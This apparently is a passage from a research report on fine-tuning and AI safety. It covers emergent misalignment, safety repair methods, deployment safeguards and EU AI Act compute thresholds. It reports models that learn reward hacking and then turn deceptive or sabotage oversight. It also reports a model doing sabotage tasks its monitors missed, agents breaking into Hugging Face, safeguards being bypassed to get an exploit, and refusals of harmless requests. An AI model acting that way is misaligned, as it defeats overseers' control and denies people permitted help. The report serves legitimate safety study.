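Even without such mistakes, safety scores can vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made the models substantially less safe in every case, but the size of the effect varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the same training setup produced one model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%. A developer who trained one model before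 adding a safeguard and one after it could therefore credit the safeguard with an improvement that came from the seed.

Scores from different tests are even harder to compare. The model that fulfilled 73–82% of requests was also Llama 3.2 1B, which failed to refuse only 7–15% in Paramkusham's experiments. Both the training data and the requests differed. Fraser and colleagues' test includes many milder requests, such as those for medical or financial advice that the model isn't qualified to give. A specialised model's score therefore means little unless its base model is given the same test, preferably with several training runs of each.

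### Emergent misalignment

A model that loses its refusals complies more often with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is stranger, because the model makes harmful suggestions that nobody asked for, often on subjects unrelated to its training.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for getting rid of humanity, although the training examples mentioned neither idea.

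Two control experiments helped identify the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Neither did training on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in the two insecure datasets were identical, so the difference must come from what the request implies about the person answering, who betrays the user by hiding a vulnerability in the code but not by supplying one for a lesson.

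The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it and then wrote sets of 6,000 questions in fields including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it recommended that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

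Other researchers have used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a financial dataset whose answers recommend putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. A careless adviser might say the same, and none of the advice is about violence or power.

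### How common the effect is

How often fine-tuning causes misalignment depends heavily on the model and the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to the test questions less than 5% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across random seeds.

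Ordinary data can dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice, but filled half of each dataset with normal conversations. Of the six resulting models, only a Qwen model trained on the financial advice was clearly affected, giving misaligned answers about 18% of the time.

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

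Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. If a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, its score would be 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
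|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Deception increased more than most other behaviours. Help with weapons of mass destruction increased least overall, which is somewhat reassuring because a change there could do the most harm. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of competence, because its scores on ordinary ability tests fell by almost 7 points.

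The two newest models were the least affected, but it is too early to say that developers have solved the problem. Domingues and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because of its unusual architecture. Their fine-tuning method reached the components that relate tokens to one another in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so a different method might have a larger effect. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

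Their results show that a short test can easily miss a change. Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but the models' answers became noticeably more discriminatory.

### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues argue that training on flawed data strengthens a persona the model learned during pretraining. Pretraining text includes the words of villains, cheats and trolls as well as those of helpful experts. Repeated bad advice is more typical of a villain than of an expert, so training a model to give it makes the model more like a villain, which affects its answers on every subject.

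To test this, the researchers used a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, became more active in all the misaligned models. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed them, which is much stronger evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be. Some models that reason in writing before they answer wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

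Giordani proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training and brings back the behaviour it had before, rather than creating new behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model and found that the misaligned version assigned about the same probability to a harmful sample answer as the version with no instruction or safety training. The safety-trained version assigned it a much lower probability.

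Wang and colleagues report results that count against the simplest form of this view. They repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version was not broadly misaligned at first, but training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which lost refusal training can't explain. Giordani could reply that this version had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, and that the wrong answers weakened that training instead.

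The two explanations are similar. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training makes it prefer a helpful one. Bad data could weaken that preference, strengthen a harmful character, or do both. The experiment with insecure code for teaching suggests that the intentions an example implies also affect the model. Giordani found that training on the same insecure answers moved the model's weights in different, sometimes opposite, directions depending on how the user framed the request.

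### What this means for ordinary domain data

Researchers made these datasets flawed on purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model on accurate medical answers or working code has no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment, and the control experiments support this. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models trained on the same questions with good answers scored close to zero for misalignment.

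Real datasets contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of mixing correct and incorrect answers depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. With data written by people rather than generated by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary errors therefore seem much less harmful than a dataset of only bad answers.

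Coding models can learn bad behaviour in a more realistic way, without anyone writing bad examples for them. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, and a model can learn to earn the reward without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the tests that check its program. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat in this way on real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

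### Keeping safety during fine-tuning

The loss of refusals is not inevitable. The most direct remedy is to keep practising refusals while the model learns its new field. Alssum and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and the most reliable was a method called dark experience replay. It stores some harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, then minimises

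L = L_domain + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where L_domain is the model's error on the new task, f(x) is its current scores for a stored request, z is the safe model's scores for the same request, and λ sets how much safety counts. The second term grows as the model drifts away from its old way of responding.

With only 250 stored examples, the method cut compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training from 66% to 0.5%, but it also lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, the protected model refused about 14% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with about 1% for a model without the protection.

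Replay only works with the right stored examples. Paramkusham tried a simpler form of replay using answers from a well-known human-preference dataset, and the models became less safe. Most of those answers were helpful replies, not refusals, so they probably trained the models further to comply. The results also varied widely between training runs. One finance model, trained three times, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests. Two other methods in the study didn't make the models safer either.

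### Repairing a model afterwards

Developers can try to repair a fine-tuned model by adding a reminder to the prompt. This is the easiest option, but it does little to reduce violations. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to behave responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The same reminder made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

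Hahm and colleagues improved on forcing the model's answer to start with "I can't". They had another model propose many openings and kept the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing ordinary ones. Refusals rose by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8%. This method only works if the developer can control the start of the model's answer, so for closed models the researchers had to add text to the end of the user's prompt instead.

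SPECTRA, published in November 2026, edits the weights directly and needs no further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the finding that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a particular direction in its internal activity. The method works as follows:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the original, safe model. The difference between the average activity for each group gives a set of candidate directions, and the researchers choose the one that best controls refusal. Call it r.
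2. Run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and find the part of a weight table W that responds to them most strongly. Call this part W̃.
3. Replace W with W′ = W + αrrᵀW̃, where α sets the strength of the edit.

The edit pushes the model's activity towards refusal mostly when a request activates the part of the network that responds to harmful content. Harmless requests should activate that part much less, so the model's answers to them should hardly change.

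The researchers tested SPECTRA on five medical, legal and finance models made from Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The table shows what percentage of harmful requests in each model's field succeeded.

| Model | Before SPECTRA | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 | 7.1 |

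The side effects were small. The Gemma finance model, which gained the most, lost 5 points on one general test, and its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by 1.3 points. That rate hardly changed for the other four models. An earlier editing method raised it by 7.5 points on average, and some methods that adjust a model while it runs made the model refuse most harmless requests.

SPECTRA has limits, however. It needs access to the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, and the researchers had to tune its settings for each model. Against a strong automated attack, the edited Llama 2 law model still failed 43% of the time and the finance model 47%. Both base models are old, and Chhabra and colleagues expect that attackers could design ways around the edit.

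Some developers don't have the original model, or have one that may not have been safe. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) take a safety direction from an unrelated general model and apply it while the specialised model writes the start of its answer. They report safety gains of up to 22.2% in coding and mathematics models, which fine-tuning had made less safe. The medical model they tested was still well aligned, and remained so under their method.

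An older approach lets the general model influence the choice of each word. Gan and colleagues found that when a Qwen model guided a mathematics model in this way, accuracy on school problems fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The mathematics model usually still reached the right answer, but the Qwen model's influence kept it writing after it should have stopped, and it often ended on a different number.

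Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. But a model that passes the usual tests may still be misaligned in some situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced the bad behaviour, but some of it reappeared when a prompt contained certain cues. Some of those cues were harmless, so a tester might not think to try them.

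All these repairs help a developer who wants the model to be safe, but they do much less to stop someone who can fine-tune it and wants it to comply with unsafe instructions. Fraser and colleagues describe work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, who cheaply fine-tuned several open-weight chat models on harmful examples. The models refused all the unsafe instructions in the test before this fine-tuning and about 1% afterwards.

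## Can deployment limits make a general model narrow?

A company that wants a specialised assistant can leave a general model's weights unchanged and control what people ask it, what it can do and who may use it. These limits can greatly reduce what customers can do with the model, but only while they remain in place.

### The layers around a model

Developers usually combine several kinds of limit.

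| Limit | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation, such as an order to discuss only banking | All the model's knowledge, which it can use whenever it fails to follow the instructions |
| Topic classifiers | Which requests reach the model, or which answers reach the user | All the model's knowledge, which is available for any request the classifier doesn't flag |
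| Limited tools | What the model can do besides writing, such as searching the web or running programs | Its ability to tell a person how to do the same things |
| Sandboxes | Which computers and networks the model's actions can affect | Its skill with computers, and anything it can tell the user |
| Vetted customers | Who can use the model, and for what | Everything, for customers who pass the checks |

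A classifier here is a small, separate model that screens for requests or answers of a certain kind. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment.

Some deployment limits protect against one danger much better than another. A coding agent in a secure sandbox can't attack a company's network, however good it is at hacking. But the sandbox doesn't stop it from answering a dangerous virology question, where the harm comes from the information in the answer.

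Combining layers helps because a request that gets past one may not get past the next. If instructions stop 95% of unwanted requests and a classifier stops 99%, 0.05% would get past both if the two failed independently. The actual share is probably higher, because a request that is hard for the model to recognise as off-topic may be hard for the classifier too.

### Do models stay on topic?

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well instructions alone keep a model to its job. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions described each assistant's role, listed what it should and shouldn't answer, and gave examples. The researchers then asked each assistant 50 questions within its field and 3,351 factual exam questions from outside it. They also asked versions of the outside questions that a language model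 had reworded to look relevant.

The table shows some of the results in English, in percent.

| Model | Weights | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
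| Qwen-3 235B | Open | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Open | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Open | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

If tested only with plain questions, Qwen-3 would seem almost never to answer outside its field. Mistral refused more of the reworded questions than Qwen-3 did, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was meant to answer.

To weigh these two kinds of mistake, Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score,

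S = 2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of on-topic questions the model accepts and R is the average of its two refusal rates. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that accepts everything. For GPT-5, R is 80.9 and S is 89.0. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 97.5.

The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did badly, refusing only 37% and 19% of the plain off-topic questions. Letting a model reason in writing before answering had large but inconsistent effects. It lowered the refusal rate on plain questions from 96.5% to 37.9% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 but raised it from 81.9% to 99.5% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

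Adding a reminder after each question to follow the original instructions often helped. With it, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of the reworded questions and accepted 98.3% of the on-topic ones. But the reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of on-topic questions from 73.7% to 37.1%, and Mistral's in Hindi from 66.6% to 18.6%. So a company has to test a fix on its own model, in every language its customers use.

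Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has failed to stay within its limits, and that this may be a sign of weaker safeguards in general. The test is a good way to measure whether instructions confine a model to a field. It measures danger less directly, because a bank assistant that answers a history question harms nobody, and a dangerous request would also have to get past the model's safety training.

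Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone persistent. If a model refuses 95.2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 20 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a scope instruction is too weak to be the only safeguard on a dangerous ability.

### Training a model to stay within its limits

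A developer can also train a model to refuse requests outside its field. This training changes the weights, so the result is no longer strictly a restricted model, but it mainly changes which requests the model answers. The knowledge can remain, as it did in the password-locked models.

OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more or less depending on the user. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the model can apply a stricter boundary for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round its cybersecurity limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in 12 such requests for the other safeguards to catch.

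OpenAI's training covers one dangerous subject. Teaching a model to refuse everything except one subject, such as banking, is a different problem, because no set of training examples can cover every other subject. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that filtering the training data can make refusal more reliable, since their models were better at refusing medical questions when medical text had been filtered out. But a developer who filters the data that strictly is no longer relying on deployment limits.

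Lei and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran, without any training. For a bank assistant built on a small Qwen-3 model, this raised the refusal rate from 50% to 70% for plain off-topic questions and from 24% to 45% for reworded ones. The assistant also refused legitimate questions slightly more often.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's November 2026 release is the clearest example of how deployment limits change a model's risk. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous Fable and Mythos pair describes those as two configurations of one model. The current two cost the same, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

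Fable is open to almost every subject and restricted in a few, whereas a banking assistant would be confined to one field. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a request in most Claude applications, an older and less capable model answers instead. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers those about biology.

The limits make little difference for most other work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The company gives only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design.

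Those scores measure abilities that are also in Fable's weights. Mowshowitz quotes a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on a research task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model, though no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The two products still carry different risks in use, because an approved Mythos customer can get this kind of help and an ordinary Fable customer should not be able to.

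The arrangement would achieve less if Anthropic put safeguards only on its best model. In Anthropic's protein design test, the next model down, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 82.6% without safeguards, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore puts safeguards on Opus 5.5 as well, and security teams also have to apply to use its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### How the limits on Fable changed

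The first Fable model, Fable 5, came out in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that researchers at Amazon soon bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities for them and in one case supplied an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

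Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to its Mythos-level models. When the two returned on 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company admitted this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

In August Anthropic changed the limits again, loosening them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% because so many had been harmless. It kept the limits on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

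Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 100 is correct. A developer that hears complaints from thousands of legitimate customers has a strong reason to relax the classifier, even if the classifier is working as intended.

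Fable 5's risks in use changed twice within three months of its release because the safeguards around the model changed. A June assessment of the product would have been out of date by August.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI takes a similar approach to cybersecurity in a two-tier programme called Daybreak. It describes Daybreak Blue as access to its general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity, and it covers offensive tasks as well as more advanced defensive ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue thus works much as Mythos does, by loosening the limits on a general model, while Red customers also get a model with different weights.

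Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI also tells them not to switch on Daybreak for products that their own customers use. Companies in a separate partner programme are an exception and can build the models into security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A partner's customers can then benefit from the model, so how well the vetting works depends partly on how carefully the partner chooses and supervises those customers.

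The tiers also affect how to read a model's test results. OpenAI's published scores for how well Astra writes exploits come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one ordinary customers get. They are useful for judging what an approved user could do, but they overstate what the default product will do for anyone else.

Limits of this kind hinder defenders. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits will prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. The safeguards may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

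### What hosting a model makes possible

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and add a classifier because the model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. Customers send requests to the model but don't have its weights. A developer in this position can watch for misuse, close an account or correct a mistake for every customer at once.

Both companies use this position to monitor their strongest models. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for a customer, and can automatically stop actions that seem unauthorised. However, in tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors detecting them.

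If the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, the classifiers, monitoring and vetting no longer apply to those copies. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train away its refusals. The developer also cannot recall the copies. Securing the weights is therefore one of the most important safeguards, and OpenAI says it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and isolates its development systems more strictly.

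If a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, they can loosen some of its limits without having the weights. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as it did in the closed models that Hahm and colleagues tested. It may also make the model less likely to follow instructions that limit its scope. But fine-tuning does not change a classifier or sandbox that runs separately, so a developer that offers it has good reason to rely on those controls and to retest each customer's version.

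The developer's own staff may also use a model without its usual limits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for a test. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, a test of the customer product would have missed the risk, because that product runs the same kind of model with the safeguards on.

### When to assess the system and when the model

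Model risk is the harm that could follow from a model's weights if nothing outside them limited their use. System risk is the harm that could come from a deployed product, including its instructions, classifiers, tools and rules about who may use it. They can be very far apart. A rough way to combine them is

expected harm ≈ (1 − q) × system risk + q × model risk

where q is the chance that somebody gets the model without its limits. Suppose the limits reduce expected harm by a factor of 100 and there is a 5% chance that the weights escape. Counting the system risk as 1, the total is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. More than four-fifths of the expected harm then comes from the unlikely case in which the limits are gone, so a developer could gain more by protecting the weights than by improving an already good classifier.

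Assessing the whole system makes sense when the question is what a product's users can do and the limits will stay in place. A hospital choosing an assistant should test it with the instructions, records and tools its staff will use. If it tested the bare model, it would learn little about whether the assistant gives patients the wrong dose. The result of the system test applies only to that set-up, so the hospital needs to repeat it when the supplier changes the model or its safeguards.

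The system can also be more dangerous than the model alone. A model that can only write text may become far more capable when a company connects it to the web, laboratory software or a payment system. Testing only the model would miss those added risks.

Assessing the model with serious elicitation and without its safeguards is right when a developer plans to release the weights or has to decide how strongly to protect them. The same is true when many products share the weights, or when the developer's staff use the model with fewer limits than customers do. In all these cases, "only for banking" describes one use of the model, and other people may be able to use it differently.

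A product built on an open-weight model needs both assessments, but they are useful to different people. Suppose an insurer puts strict limits on a claims assistant that runs on an open-weight Qwen model. A system test can show whether the assistant is safe for the insurer's customers. The limits don't stop a criminal from downloading the original model, but the insurer hasn't increased that risk unless its fine-tuning has added a dangerous skill and its version of the weights leaks.

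## What should count as proof of narrow risk under compute-based rules?

The EU AI Act regulates AI products based on how people use them. It also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply whatever the model's eventual use, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A company therefore can't avoid the model rules by selling a general model only to hospitals. It might avoid them by showing that the model can do very little outside medicine, but the Commission has not explained how much evidence that would take.

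### Two compute thresholds

The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission counts code as text, so the presumption also covers a model trained from scratch only on source code. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

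The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and it may use benchmarks in future. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²². The threshold is now higher, but at least 201 models still meet it and another 126 might, according to a count by Epoch AI cited by the technology news site The Stack.

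Developers' compute estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. The first Mellum took about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, which differs from the threshold by much less than that margin.

The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions.

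The Act itself sets the higher threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as having systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can place a model in this class even if it was trained with less compute.

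The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it did not change the articles that classify these models and set their developers' duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, still contains the 10²⁵ presumption. The amendments postpone the rules for many high-risk AI products to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for models were not delayed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

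### Which models does the Commission consider narrow?

The guidelines give examples of models that would not count as general-purpose. One is a language model trained with only 10²² FLOP that can't perform a wide range of tasks. The others were all trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Does the Commission presume it is general-purpose? | Why it would fall outside the rules |
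|---|---|---|
| Turns speech into text, or text into speech | Yes | It can do only that task well |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics, or sound effects | Yes | It can do only that task well |
| Sharpens images or fills in missing parts | Yes | It can do only that task well |
| Plays chess or video games | No | It generates no language, and its tasks are narrow |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | It generates no language, and its tasks are narrow |

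None of these examples is a language model for code, mathematics, medicine or finance. In each one, the form of the output limits what a user can get from the model. A finance model that can only label headlines "positive" or "negative" is similar and would probably qualify. A coding assistant that answers questions in ordinary English is much harder to compare with a chess program. Before issuing the guidelines, the European Commission also said that a model fine-tuned to excel in one domain may still be general enough to count.

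A developer can argue that its language model is an exception too. The guidelines give no procedure for this at the lower threshold, so in practice the developer has to decide for itself and be ready to defend its decision if the AI Office asks.

The exception depends on how many tasks a model can do, not how dangerous those tasks are. If a model could only find and exploit software flaws, and the Commission accepted this as a narrow set of tasks, the model would also escape the systemic-risk rules, which apply only to general-purpose models.

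### Contesting the systemic-risk classification

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training is complete. The developer can include arguments that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

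According to the European Commission, the developer should include whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects those capabilities:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it
- the training methods
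- the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how much it can take in at once
- the tools it is likely to use

The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first show the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The developer must carry out its systemic-risk duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

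Safeguards generally do not help a developer's case. The European Commission explains that they can reduce a systemic risk but do not change the fact that the model presents one. The developer of a restricted model therefore can't rely on instructions, classifiers or customer vetting. Data filtering is different because it affects what the model learns, and the Commission accepts information about how training data was selected as evidence. Unlearning should count as evidence about capability if it removes an ability, but it is closer to a safeguard if it only hides the ability, and relearning tests could help tell the two apart.

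A provider can also win its case for a model that isn't narrow. The Commission expects the standard for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. A medical model that nearly matched the best general models two years ago might now fall well short of them, even though it could still give as much help with a pathogen. It is also unclear how the comparison works for a model that matches the best models in only one field, such as hacking.

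### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of the new version, with the legal duties of a developer, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this level.

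A modification can use a great deal of compute and still fall below the one-third threshold. Alibaba's specialised training of its largest Qwen2.5-Coder model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming it began from the fully trained general model, that is about 31% of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the general training, so another company that did the same training would have stayed just under the threshold. The test doesn't apply to Alibaba because it trained both models itself, and the Commission treats every version that one company makes from the same pretraining run as the same model.

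If a company does not know how much compute the original model took to train and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a general base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and then received another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of medical training. The total is

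8 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and a third of the compute for the base model is

(8 × 10²⁴) / 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The base model's training compute is above the 10²³ threshold but below the 10²⁵ threshold. The medical model's total is above both, and its medical training used more than a third as much compute as the base model's training.

If one company did all the training, it has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Because the Commission treats the medical and general versions as the same model, those duties seem to cover the general version too.

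If a separate medical company did the extra training, it becomes the provider of the modified model. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the changes it made, but its systemic-risk duties apply to the modified model. The base model's developer keeps its ordinary duties for the base model.

The second result depends on adding the two amounts of compute together. The guidelines explain how a company takes on systemic-risk duties by modifying a model, but only for base models that already have systemic risk, which this one does not. However, under an annex, developers should count the compute that went into any weights they start from, so the medical company should count all 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

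Smaller amounts of medical training give different results.

| Medical training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Total above 10²⁵? | Medical training above a third of the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

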